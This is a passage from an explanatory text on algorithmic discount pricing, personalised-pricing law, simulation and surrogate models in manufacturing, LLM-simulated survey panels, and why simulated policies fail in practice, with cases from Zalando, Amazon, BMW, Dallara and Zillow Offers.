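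Even so, the campaign system doesn't use double machine learning. It treats the discount as one input among many and learns from past campaigns, where at least deep discounts are common. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023), by Zalando's forecasters, described causal forecasting as still "in its infancy".

Even a model that is accurate on average can mislead an optimiser. The optimiser looks for the discount with the best forecast, so it tends to pick ones where the forecast is too optimistic. Birr and colleagues simulated a shop and trained two versions of their forecasting model, which were almost equally accurate. They let the optimiser choose discounts using each version and compared the results with those from a perfect forecast. With the first version, predicted immediate profit was 15% higher than with the perfect forecast, but actual immediate profit was 7% lower. With the second,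 predicted profit was 6% lower and actual profit was 8% lower. Long-term profit, which the optimiser was maximising, hardly differed between the two versions, but the first version's revenue and profit figures would have badly misled a manager who relied on them.

When the data don't make clear how customers will respond, a pricing system could leave the price alone. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT*, works out when that is the better choice. Suppose the system recommends raising a price by 10 cents, but the best increase is only 3 cents. Following the recommendation would put the price 7 cents above the best one, compared with 3 cents below if the price stayed the same. If profit falls with the square of the distance from the best price, following the recommendation is better only when the best change is, on average, more than half the recommended one.

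Cadahia Delgado built a system that checks its own evidence and tested it in simulated markets where a manufacturer sells through independent shops. The system cut the share of harmful price changes from 9.9% to 0.2% in one market and from 35.7% to 3.6% in another. However, it did not act on 52% and 87% of the products with good enough data, and it earned less than a system that always acted in both main scenarios. When the only problem is too little evidence, it flags the product for an experiment. An experiment is the most reliable remedy because a randomly chosen price can't depend on how well the product was selling.

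### Zalando's 23 live tests

Zalando ran 23 A/B tests in 12 countries between October 2023 and October 2024. The tests lasted 4 to 10 days, 7 on average, and covered 6.2 million articles, counting the same article separately in each country. In each test, the algorithm set the discounts for half the articles, while the other half kept the old, partly manual discounts. Zalando split the articles at random but kept similar ones together, so that a discounted shoe was less likely to take sales from a near-identical one in the other half.

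| Measure | Change under the algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | +6.0% | +0.8% to +11.0% |
| Revenue | +2.2% | −0.8% to +5.3% |
| Sales after returns | +0.6% | −3.1% to +4.3% |

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Alibaba's pilot, which started with problem products. However, the interval for profit is wide and includes gains of 1% or 2%. Zalando would have adopted the algorithm even without a gain, because it required only that the algorithm do no harm. The algorithm also replaced a lot of laborious work.

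In Germany, one of Zalando's largest markets, sales rose by 16.7%, revenue by 17.9% and profit by 16.7%. Birr and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may do better in big markets, where it has more data to learn from. Luck may also have helped, because the most striking result among a dozen countries usually overstates the true effect. Profit in Germany grew no faster than revenue, so Zalando earned more there by selling more, whereas across all the tests it earned more on roughly the same sales.

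The main limitation of tests lasting about a week is that they measured profit during the campaign, while the algorithm maximises long-term profit. In the shoe example, a one-week test would have favoured 30% off, which earned €2,400 against €1,600 for 10% off, although 10% off earns more over the season. An algorithm that undervalued unsold stock would sell it off too cheaply and could still do very well in a one-week test. To check for this, Zalando would have to follow both groups of articles until the end of the season.

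Higher sales in a campaign week may also reduce sales in later weeks. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) examines 1990s data from Dominick's, an American supermarket chain. When Dominick's changed its regular prices by 10%, sales in the product category changed by only about 3%, but the response to temporary cuts was several times larger. This is probably partly because customers bought early what they would have bought anyway. Both halves of Zalando's tests were in a sale, so early buying affects the comparison only to the extent that the algorithm's discounts were deeper or applied to different goods. Over several seasons, customers may learn to wait for the next campaign. Competitors may respond too, and prices may rise if they also use algorithms.

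The tests also cannot show how much each change contributed to the 6%, because Zalando introduced daily forecasts and an explicit objective at the same time as it dropped many manual adjustments.

### What the staff still decide

Birr and colleagues call the system a decision-support tool and say that Zalando keeps human oversight because somebody has to answer for the financial results. The system calculates a complete set of discounts for each of several values of α. Staff see the predicted revenue, profit and average discount for each set, and choose one. They can also intervene when something unforeseen happens, such as the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020.

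The algorithm now makes most of the algorithmic pricing decisions in Zalando's campaigns. Of the four arrangements of authority, this looks like action after approval, but people approve several hundred thousand prices as a package. Nobody can check each one, so the system in effect prices an individual shoe unattended. A manager who looks at totals would notice if the average discount doubled, but probably not if one brand of boots was 70% off by mistake.

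### A price for each product or for each customer

Zalando's algorithm sets a single price for each article in a country, and every customer there sees that price. In its tests, the company split articles into groups rather than customers, to avoid charging two people different prices for the same shoe.

Other companies have charged customers different prices for the same item. International Business Times UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) describes an investigation of the American grocery-delivery company Instacart, in which nearly 400 volunteers bought identical baskets from the same shops at the same time. They found at least two prices for 74% of the items, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said that the differences came from randomised A/B tests that didn't use personal data to set prices, and it ended the tests in December 2025. The distinction may not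 matter much to the customer who pays more, but it matters legally because most of the new American rules concern personalised pricing, in which a company uses data about a customer to decide what that customer pays.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, reported that grocers, clothing companies and others were hiring firms to help them personalise prices. The data they used included shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in an online basket (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). In August 2026 the agency proposed to treat secret personalised pricing as a possible breach of the law against unfair and deceptive practices. Companies would have to tell customers that a price is personal and what kinds of data it is based on. The FTC says it has no power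 to ban the practice in all circumstances, and National Law Review's *FTC Signals Increased Scrutiny of Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) notes that the proposal creates no new legal obligations.

The states have gone further. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a law firm's survey from September 2026, sets out their rules:

| State | Rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Businesses must label a price that an algorithm has set using the customer's personal data | 10 November 2025 |
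| Maryland | Large food shops and food-delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for most groceries | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not personalise prices; other businesses selling online must generally disclose it | 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Nobody may use personal data to vary the price of groceries, including household and pet supplies | 1 August 2027 |

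The three acts of 2026, in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey, all make exceptions for loyalty schemes, certain discounts and genuine differences in cost. Separate antitrust laws cover algorithms that use competitors' data.

New York may soon ban personalized pricing instead of just requiring a label. The legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026, but the bill still needs Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. She has until 31 December to act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still urging her to sign around 1 December, according to the Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*. The bill would raise the maximum penalty from $1,000 per violation to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

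A system like Zalando's could keep operating under the bill. The text published by the New York State Assembly (2025) expressly allows end-of-season sales, flash sales and prices based on stock levels, as long as they are open to everyone and use no personal data. Personal discounts are harder cases. According to a memo from the state attorney general's office, cited in WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026), a shop could send a family coupons for things they often buy but couldn't offer a discount to tempt someone into buying an item left in an online basket. The head of the state's grocery association said its members would stop offering loyalty programmes if the bill became law as written.

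New York City's council passed a similar ban on 12 November 2026, without waiting for the governor. The mayor has said he will sign it, and it takes effect a year after he does. It also requires a business that offers even a lawful personal discount to be able to tell any customer who asks which of their data it considered in setting the price, and how. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) describes this duty as perhaps the hardest to carry out.

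## How are designs tested on simulated factories and simulated customers?

A company rarely chooses a factory layout or the shape of a car, so it has few past results to learn from. Simulation lets it compare designs before building any of them. Engineers simulate machines and airflow, and some companies now also simulate customers by having language models answer market-research questions in their place.

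### Simulating a production line

Most factory simulators use discrete-event simulation. The program keeps a list of upcoming events, such as "tester 2 finishes a panel at 10:04:25". It jumps to the earliest one, updates the machines and queues involved, adds any events that follow, and repeats. Because it skips the time between events, it can simulate months of production in under a second.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of monocrystalline silicon photovoltaic module assembly lines based on simulation model*, built a simulator of a Chinese solar-panel line from stopwatch timings of its stations. Each panel spent 25 seconds in one of two electrical testers, so the testers could handle at most 2 × 86,400 / 25 = 6,912 panels a day. The simulated line made 6,637, which kept the testers busy 96% of the time, while the other inspection stations were idle or blocked at least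 a third of the time. Cutting the test to 20 seconds raised the testers' capacity by 25% but the line's output by only 6%, to 7,038, because another part of the line then limited production. The paper presents 7,038 as a practical result, but the simulator gave the identical figure, so it is probably a prediction.

Output isn't always the right thing to maximise. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) describes a small invented electronics factory in which two planning methods both delivered all 40 monitors on time. One earned 1,766, while the other earned 1,732, mainly because it bought and stored more parts.

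BMW keeps digital twins of more than 30 production sites. Before it launches a new model, it must check that the car can pass through the existing line without hitting anything. According to a June 2025 company press release, Schmerbeck's *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*, staff used to guide a real car body through the line by hand, often over several weekends, and sometimes had to empty and clean the paint shop's dipping tanks first. The twin combines construction data with 3D scans to simulate the car's path, which takes three days instead of almost four weeks. BMW also expects to cut planning costs by up to 30%.

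A twin can also help with a line that is already running. *Digital Twin-based Smart Manufacturing* describes a 2025 system that reassigns a disrupted machine's work to other machines and simulates the new arrangement at about 400 times real speed, so an eight-hour shift takes 72 seconds. Siemens, which sells digital-twin software, reports that PepsiCo raised throughput at an American Gatorade plant by 20% within three months. PYMNTS's *PepsiCo Partners With Siemens and Nvidia on AI Digital Twins* calls the 20% an estimate. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much similar plants improved over the same period.

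### A welding workshop and the wrong crane

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) describes a workshop's design in detail, from the model to the recommendation. The workshop welds the steel joints of offshore wind-turbine foundations, and engineers had already designed it with a conventional simulator. Each foundation needs 12 joints, and the workshop has to finish one foundation every five working days. Parts go through cutting, assembly, hand welding, robot welding and several inspections, and defective ones go back for rework. Thirteen workers share four overhead cranes and two rail carts.

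An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, received a description of about 2,400 words and built its own simulator of the workshop. In one run, it then tested changes. A foundation took 5.14 working days with two pairs of weld inspectors and 4.88 with three, but adding a fourth pair or a second welder saved only about 0.02 days more. The agent chose the number of workstations and workers using a genetic algorithm, a search program that simulates a set of designs, keeps the better ones, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. It found a design with 20 workstations and workers in total, instead of 24, that still took only 4.89 days.

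The agent also wrote the simulator three times from scratch in Python. The three versions' results agreed, but their foundations took about 6% longer than in the engineers' original model. Pernas-Álvarez, who had helped to write the original, and Crespo-Pereira went through it stage by stage and found that it marked the wrong crane as in use while workers fitted the parts together. Correcting this raised the original's result from 4.84 days to 4.98. The agent then built nine new simulators from a corrected description, and all nine gave results within 0.4% of that figure.

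With the extra 0.14 days, the corrected workshop met its weekly target in only about half of the simulated runs. The first description given to the agent contained the same error, so the search that saved four workstations and workers also relied on the wrong crane. Someone would have to repeat that search before cutting any workstations or workers.

Errors like this are hard to catch because a simulator with a wrong rule runs as smoothly as a correct one. On 18 smaller modelling tasks, the same agent built a correct simulator in 93 of 108 attempts, usually in about two minutes. Across all 243 attempts in the main tests, which included a second AI model, 30 produced a simulator that ran normally but gave wrong answers. An automatic check that each simulator could start and run caught none of them. The instructions for one task included the statement that demand "has doubled". The starting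 data already included the doubling, but all nine attempts doubled it again.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira recommend comparing each simulator with one built independently. The agent's versions of the workshop cost $2 to $50 each, so a company can afford to build two. But two simulators based on the same wrong description can still give matching results, and nobody in this case compared either with a working workshop.

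### Replacing a slow simulation with a fast one

The workshop simulator runs in a fraction of a second, so a search program can try thousands of designs. Simulating airflow around a car takes much longer because the simulator divides the surrounding space into millions of small cells and calculates how air moves between them. One detailed car simulation can take hours or even days on a large computing cluster, according to *A Mixture of Experts Gating Network for Enhanced Surrogate Modeling* (2025).

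Engineers therefore train a surrogate, a fast model that imitates the slow simulator. They run the simulator on a few hundred designs and train a neural network to predict its output from each design's shape. The network can then predict the output for a new shape in seconds or less.

Dallara, an Italian racing-car maker, and IBM built a surrogate, a neural network that approximates a simulation, for a simplified Le Mans car. Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Faster by Design*, trained and tested it on 625 simulations covering six driving conditions on straights and in corners. The network predicts the air pressure and friction at each of about 4.8 million points on the car's surface. Adding these up over the surface gives the drag, which slows the car, and the downforce, which presses it onto the track. The network also uses information about which points are neighbours along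 the surface. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wing may be millimetres apart but have very different pressures, and surrogates that consider only distance tend to blur those pressures together.

On average, the surrogate's drag estimates were within 0.6% of the slow simulator's, and its downforce estimates were within 0.7%. Dallara set two accuracy thresholds for drag in advance but keeps the values secret. The surrogate was accurate enough for trying out ideas on all 20 parts of the car, and for replacing the slow simulator in some design phases on 18 of them.

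Thumiger and colleagues used the surrogate to choose the angle of the diffuser, the rising section of floor at the back of the car. A steeper diffuser adds downforce, but beyond about 1.5 to 2 degrees the gain levels off while drag keeps growing. The best ratio of downforce to drag lies between 1 and 2 degrees. The surrogate produced the whole curve in seconds, while the slow simulator needed tens of thousands of processor-hours, and the two curves agreed closely. The surrogate is less reliable at 4 degrees, where it had no training examples nearby, and it tends to smooth out sharp pressure peaks.

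The 0.6% is the difference from another simulation, though, not from a car on a track. Thumiger and colleagues list calibration with wind-tunnel and track data as a next step. The same limit applies in other fields, such as chemical process design. *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026) notes that its surrogates can only be as good as the process simulator that supplied all of their data.

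Building a surrogate only pays off if a company will use it often enough. *Physics Enhanced Deep Surrogates for the Phonon Boltzmann Transport Equation* (2025) gives a formula for the break-even point. The surrogate saves computing time when

K × N × T > K × n × t + M × T + L

where K is the number of designs to optimise, N and n are the numbers of trials per design with the slow simulator and the surrogate, T and t are the times per trial, M is the number of slow simulations needed for training, and L is the training time. Suppose a slow simulation takes 10 hours and optimising one design takes 50 of them, or 500 hours. A surrogate needs 400 slow simulations and 20 hours of training, 4,020 hours in all, after which each search takes minutes. The surrogate pays off from the ninth design, even if each winner then gets a final 10-hour check in the slow simulator.

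### Checking the winners and approving the design

That final check matters because a search program favours designs that the surrogate overrates, just as Zalando's optimiser favoured discounts with over-optimistic forecasts. *CANTO* (2026) shows the full procedure on simplified car shapes. It used 500 airflow simulations, 400 to train a surrogate and 100 for validation and testing. The search started from the acceptable shape with the lowest drag and used the surrogate to calculate how each small change in shape would affect drag and lift. The researchers then ran the optimised shapes through the original simulator, using about 22 million cells and 133,333 time steps for each.

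Without such a check, a reported gain may exist only in the surrogate model. *Data-Driven Differential Evolution in Tire Industry Extrusion* (2025) reports a 65% average cut in the time a tyre-making process takes to reach steady quality. The trained model appears to have predicted this cut, and nobody seems to have measured it in the plant.

A physical test can also reveal errors that the surrogate and the slow simulator share. Researchers built some of the microwave circuits optimised in *Accurate modeling of microwave structures in constrained domains using global sensitivity analysis*, and their measurements agreed satisfactorily with the simulation. They attributed the small differences to manufacturing, assembly and the connectors. Researchers also 3D-printed and crushed four structures optimised in *Optimized mechano-fluidic metamaterials inspired by deep-sea sponges*, and the measured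 stiffness was within 5% of the simulated value. Circuits and small lattices are cheap to build and test, but a welding workshop can't have a prototype, so its designers depend much more on the simulator.

In the two main cases, people still approve the design. Dallara's engineers checked every simulated configuration against the loads they expected, and the company wants the surrogate to speed up their work without entirely replacing the slow simulator. In Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira's approach, the human modeller sets the question, compares the model with reality and makes the decision, while the agent builds and tests the model.

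One reason is that automating such a rare approval would save little, since an engineer's week costs little compared with the building. Another is that the objective rarely includes everything that matters. A search for a low-drag shape can return a panel that no press can form, unless an engineer has written that limit into the search.

### Building a panel of simulated customers

An efficient factory can still make a product that nobody wants. Before a launch, consumer-goods companies usually show the idea to a few hundred people and ask them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they are to buy it. In a simulated panel, a language model answers the same question in the role of one customer after another.

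*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more favourable tests of simulated customers. The researchers work at Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, a consultancy, so they have an interest in the method's success. They used 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human respondents in total. For each respondent, they gave a language model the person's known details, such as age, gender, location and income, showed it the product idea and asked how likely it was to buy the product.

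When the model had to reply with a number, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. So the researchers let it answer in a sentence, such as "I'd probably buy it, the price isn't too bad", and converted the sentence into a rating. A second program measures how close the sentence is in meaning to five reference statements, one for each rating. Subtracting the lowest similarity and scaling the rest to add up to 100% gives a probability for each rating. With invented similarities:

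| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference statement | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| After subtracting the lowest | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Probability | 0% | 7.5% | 20% | 40% | 32.5% |

Maier and colleagues scored the simulated panels in two ways. The ranking score measures whether products that people liked more also did better with the simulated panel. Two groups of real people don't agree perfectly either, so the researchers split the human respondents in half and used the correlation between the halves as the maximum. If that correlation is 0.70 and the simulated panel's correlation with people is 0.63, the score is 0.63/0.70 = 90%. The spread score is 1 minus the largest gap between the shares of people and simulated customers who chose a given rating or lower. If 30% of people but 90% of simulated customers chose 3 or lower,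 and no other gap is larger, the score is 0.4.

| Panel | Ranking score | Spread score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering with a number | 80% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, answering in a sentence | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, answering in a sentence | about 90% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, in a sentence but with no personal details | 50% | 0.91 |

The last row shows why a panel needs both scores. Without personal details, the model rated almost every product favourably. Real people had done much the same, so the spread of its ratings closely matched theirs, but the panel was poor at picking out the better products.

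A 90% ranking score is high for a method that needs no training on past surveys. A conventional prediction program trained on half of the surveys scored only 65% on the other half. But the researchers had adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. The simulated customers reproduced differences by age and income better than those by gender or region. They may do well with toothpaste because people discuss it at length online, and Maier and colleagues warn against expecting the same for unfamiliar products. The surveys also measured what people said they would buy, which can differ from what they do buy.

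### Right about the direction, wrong about the spread

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested eleven language models on nine published experiments about business decisions. Independent teams had recently repeated all nine with human participants, which gave a reliable set of human answers. The experiments covered stock orders, forecasts, auctions, contracts, queues and information sharing between companies. The models received nearly the same instructions as the people had. An experiment counted as reproduced if every effect it tested appeared in the same direction and was statistically significant at the 1% level.

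The two best models, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen, reproduced seven of the nine experiments, and the weakest model reproduced one. Across all models and experiments, 54 of 99 attempts succeeded. All 11 models reproduced the forecasting experiment, and nine models reproduced an experiment much like the sandwich problem, in which people order too few of a high-profit product and too many of a low-profit one.

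No model fully reproduced the experiment on queues, in which customers decide whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. Some customers may know how good the product is, so a short wait can be a bad sign, like an empty restaurant, and a long wait can be a good one. Some models treated a long wait as a good sign but ignored the warning in a short one. The GPT models responded to the short wait but not the long one.

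Even when the direction was right, the size of the effect could be far off. In the forecasting experiment, participants decided how much of their last error to carry over into the next forecast. In a stable market the right share was 0, and people used 0.59 while GPT-4 used 0.16. In an unstable market the right share was 0.94, and people used 0.89 while GPT-4 used 0.33. GPT-4 passed the test because, like people, it overreacted in the first market and underreacted in the second, but a company using it to predict its planners' behaviour would have badly misjudged how much they adjust their forecasts.

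The models' answers also varied too little. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the models' answers would have to move, on average, to match people's. For Meta's LLaMA-70B, one of the stronger models, the difference in spread explained over 70% of this distance in four of the nine experiments. People's stock orders ranged widely, while the models chose the same few numbers, often repeating one order round after round. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first mostly shifted the average answer. Adjusting the settings that control randomness helped more consistently, but finding the right settings requires human data for comparison.

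All of those models are old by now, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, included newer ones that do. They used the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order from the next in line, and small changes in customer demand tend to grow into large swings in orders. The table shows the variance of those orders, a measure of how much they swing, when the players couldn't see each other's stock:

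| Players | Median variance | Average variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 58 |
| GPT-5, a reasoning model | 13.9 | 31 |
| People, first university | 20.5 | 8,434 |
| People, second university | 30.9 | 1,148 |

The median results for people and language models are fairly similar. The human averages are much higher because orders got out of control in a few cases, which hardly ever happened with the models. GPT-5 was steadier than GPT-4.1 and so even less like people. Jiang and colleagues see this steadiness as an advantage for detecting the effect of a change, such as letting companies see each other's stock. But it is a drawback for a company that wants to know how large a warehouse it needs to survive a bad year.

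### How a wrong spread leads to a wrong price

Suppose a company wants to price a new lunchbox that costs £2 to make. Of 100 real customers, 50 would pay up to £4 and 50 up to £8, an average of £6. Of 100 simulated customers, 10 would pay up to £5, 80 up to £6 and 10 up to £7, which also averages £6.

| Price | Buyers in the panel | Profit in the panel | Real buyers | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
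| £4 | 100 | £200 | 100 | £200 |
| £5 | 100 | £300 | 50 | £150 |
| £6 | 90 | £360 | 50 | £200 |
| £7 | 10 | £50 | 50 | £250 |
| £8 | 0 | £0 | 50 | £300 |

The panel's best price is £6, with an expected profit of £360. Real customers would produce a profit of only £200 at that price, and £300 at £8. The panel's average willingness to pay is exactly right, but the profit at any price depends on how many people would pay at least that much.

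The same problem affects the choice of products. A snack that everyone rates 3 out of 5 may sell to nobody, while one that half the customers rate 5 and half rate 1 has the same average but could sell very well. A panel that answers 3 for both snacks would hide this difference.

The spread matters less when a company only needs to cut 40 ideas to five, as long as the ranking is roughly right and few of the ideas divide opinion. Maier and colleagues suggest screening ideas with simulated customers and saving human panels for the most promising ones. To price the lunchbox, the company would still need answers from real people or, better, a live test at several prices.

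## Why can a policy that wins in simulation fail in the business?

At a price of £6, the lunchbox earned £360 from the simulated customers but would earn only £200 from real ones. The £160 difference is a simulation gap. It arose because the simulated customers didn't behave like real ones. A gap can also arise because the simulator gets the workings of the business wrong, its data are incomplete, the world changes after training, other people respond to the policy, or the company tried many policies and picked one that did well by luck. These causes need different remedies. For example, more data reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a wrong rule in the simulator.

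### When deliveries are late and incomplete

Amazon's first simulator for stock orders assumed that each order arrives in full and all at once, after an uncertain delay. Amazon's researchers Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, describe how real suppliers differ. They may send 75 units when the retailer ordered 100, spread one order over several shipments, or accept only full cases, so that the ordering system has to round the quantity. A more realistic rule is

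units arriving j weeks after the order = min(a, U) × ρ_j

where a is the quantity ordered after rounding, U is the most the supplier can send, and ρ_j is the share that arrives in week j. If the retailer orders 100 units, the supplier has 75, and 60% arrive after two weeks and 40% after four, the warehouse gets 45 units and then 30. A policy trained in the simple simulator has learnt to count on all 100 in a single delivery.

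Amazon usually can't see how much a supplier had available, so Andaz and colleagues trained a neural network on past purchase orders for 250,000 products to generate realistic sequences of deliveries. They then trained a new ordering policy in the simulator using this network. On a later year of data, replayed with the realistic deliveries, training with realistic deliveries instead of simple ones raised the policy's score from 109.6 to 117.8, compared with 100 for a standard base stock rule.

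Three live trials compared these policies with Amazon's existing system. Each lasted several months and covered thousands of products. "Reward" is sales revenue minus the cost of the goods received.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries in training | Simple | Realistic | Realistic |
| Reward | No significant change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
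| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No significant change |
| Sales | No significant change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

Trial 1 is the 26-week test in which Madeka and colleagues reported about 12% less stock. Andaz and colleagues put the reduction at 15.2%. The policy ordered 31% more units but held less stock and sold no more, so many of the extra units presumably never arrived. When Andaz and colleagues replayed the trial in both simulators, the one with realistic deliveries predicted the change in stock better, and the real result fell within its margin of error. Before Trial 3, their simulations led them to expect the policy to hold about as much stock as the existing system, and it held 3.3% more.

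The simulator predicted financial results less reliably. The gain was 17.8% in simulation but 3.5% and 2.7% in the live trials. Some of that difference is not due to the simulator, because the comparisons covered different years and used different baselines, a standard rule in simulation and Amazon's production system in the live trials.

Amazon's simulator still isn't accurate in detail. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two live deployments, one of about 20,000 products for a year and one of about 100,000 for three months. Even with the real demand, prices and delivery times as inputs, the simulator's weekly total of arriving goods was off by 12% to 13% on average. For single products in the year-long deployment, simulated sales closely matched real sales, but real orders were only about 70% as large as simulated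 ones and often didn't rise and fall with them from week to week. One possible reason is that the simulator leaves out other software that changes orders before they go out.

A policy can also fail where software connects it to the business. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026) deals with software that assigns jobs in industrial plants. A simulator pauses while the policy decides, but a plant keeps running, so the chosen machine may have broken down or started another job by the time the instruction arrives. The paper proposes a layer of software between the policy and the plant. This layer gives the policy a consistent snapshot of the plant, checks that the chosen action is possible, and cancels it if an important update comes in first. It also records what the policy chose separately from what the plant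 did, so engineers can tell a bad decision from a good one that went wrong in execution.

### Data from the old system

Even a simulator with the right rules depends on records from when the business ran its old policy. Those records miss some demand on days when a product sold out. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) points out that this demand is hard to estimate, because customers who find an empty shelf may switch products, give up or come back later. If ten customers find no coffee on Wednesday and buy it on Thursday, a simulator that estimates Wednesday's missing demand will count them on both days.

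In the year-long deployment, products were randomly assigned to the new policy or the old one. This let Wang and colleagues test the assumption behind any replay of past data, that orders don't affect demand or delivery times. Demand and delivery times differed slightly between the two groups, so the assumption is only roughly true.

Even accurate records can be a worse guide than an imperfect simulator, though, when a new policy changes the business they describe. Amazon needs to forecast how many goods will reach its warehouses each week, which depends on its ordering policy. Wang and colleagues trained one forecasting model on real data from earlier policies and another on simulated data from the new one. In one deployment, which lasted three months, the model trained on real data was off by 25% to 28%, and the one trained on simulated data by 9% to 15%. In the other, the model trained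 on simulated data was better by only one to three percentage points.

### The luckiest of 100 policies

Suppose a company tests 100 equally good policies in a flawless simulator. Each test uses a limited sample of products and weeks, so each result has a standard error of 2%, which means about two thirds of the results fall within 2% of the true value. Each policy has only a 2.3% chance of looking at least 4% better than it is, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 will. If any do, the company will choose one of them, because it picks the policy that looks best.

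On average, the highest of 100 such results is 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the "best" policy looks 5% better than it is. The error grows slowly with the number of policies:

| Policies tested | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard errors | With a standard error of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% |

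Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that even when every estimate is right on average, the option chosen for having the highest estimate tends to perform worse than estimated. In this example, all the policies are equally good, so the choice harms the company only if it spends money on the rollout because it expects a 5% gain.

The effect is weaker when some policies are truly better than others, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. For three policies whose true values are one standard error apart, the best one wins 73% of the time, and the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard errors. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

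Their remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, by more when the measurements are noisier:

adjusted result = average + w × (measured result − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the policies' true values. The company can estimate τ from the results. Suppose the 100 results have a variance of 5 and a standard error of 2%. The standard error accounts for 2² = 4 of that variance, which leaves 1 for real differences between policies, so w = 1/5. A policy that measured 6% above the average is then probably about 1.2% better than average.

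A simpler remedy is to retest the winning policy on fresh data, where chance is unlikely to favour it as much again. This corrects only random error. A simulator in which suppliers always deliver in full will still favour policies that keep too little stock in reserve, however many fresh samples the company runs.

### Zillow's house-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, repaired and resold houses. On the earnings call where it announced the closure of this business, Zillow (2021) explained that the plan depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. The company had used historical data and many simulations to test whether it could do this, and aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even.

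A break-even offer is roughly the forecast resale price minus the costs of repairing, holding and selling the house. With a forecast of $420,000 and costs of $20,000, Zillow could offer $400,000. If the house then sold for 5% less than forecast, Zillow would lose $21,000, or about 5% of what it paid.

Early in 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, said that the company decided to grow based on its first-quarter results, while its forecasting was failing to keep up with the market. In the second quarter it made 5.76% on its houses, nearly three times the upper end of its target range. Then price growth slowed sharply, and Zillow found that it had agreed to pay more for houses than it could resell them for. According to Michigan Public (2021), it bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Zillow was also short of repair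 capacity, so houses waited longer and it was exposed to price changes for longer. For the fourth quarter it expected to lose 5% to 7%.

Zillow (2021) reported a $422 million pre-tax loss for its Homes division in the third quarter, including $304 million written off because it had bought houses for more than it now expected to sell them for. For all of 2021, Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US regulator, reports an $881 million pre-tax loss for the division, including $408 million in write-downs. The rest included staff, interest and the cost of closing down. The division had already lost $320 million in 2020, before the bad forecasts. The losses come to about $60,000 per house sold in 2020 and $57,000 in 2021. This comparison is rough because the 2021 loss includes write-downs on houses that Zillow hadn't yet sold, but it suggests that the business had a cost problem as well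 as a forecasting problem.

The forecasts then became too pessimistic. Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) reported that the remaining houses were selling faster and on better terms than the company had projected.

Owners' responses to the offers could have made all of this worse. Suppose the software values three houses, each worth $400,000, at $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. Its valuations are right on average. If Zillow offers those amounts and only the first owner refuses, it pays an average of $410,000. This is the optimiser's curse again, except that the owners do the selecting. Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said on the call that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to Zillow. If those sellers had received the most generous tenth of all offers, and the offers had a standard error of 5%, Zillow would have overpaid by 8.8% on average.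 The real effect must have been smaller, because some owners accept a low offer to sell quickly.

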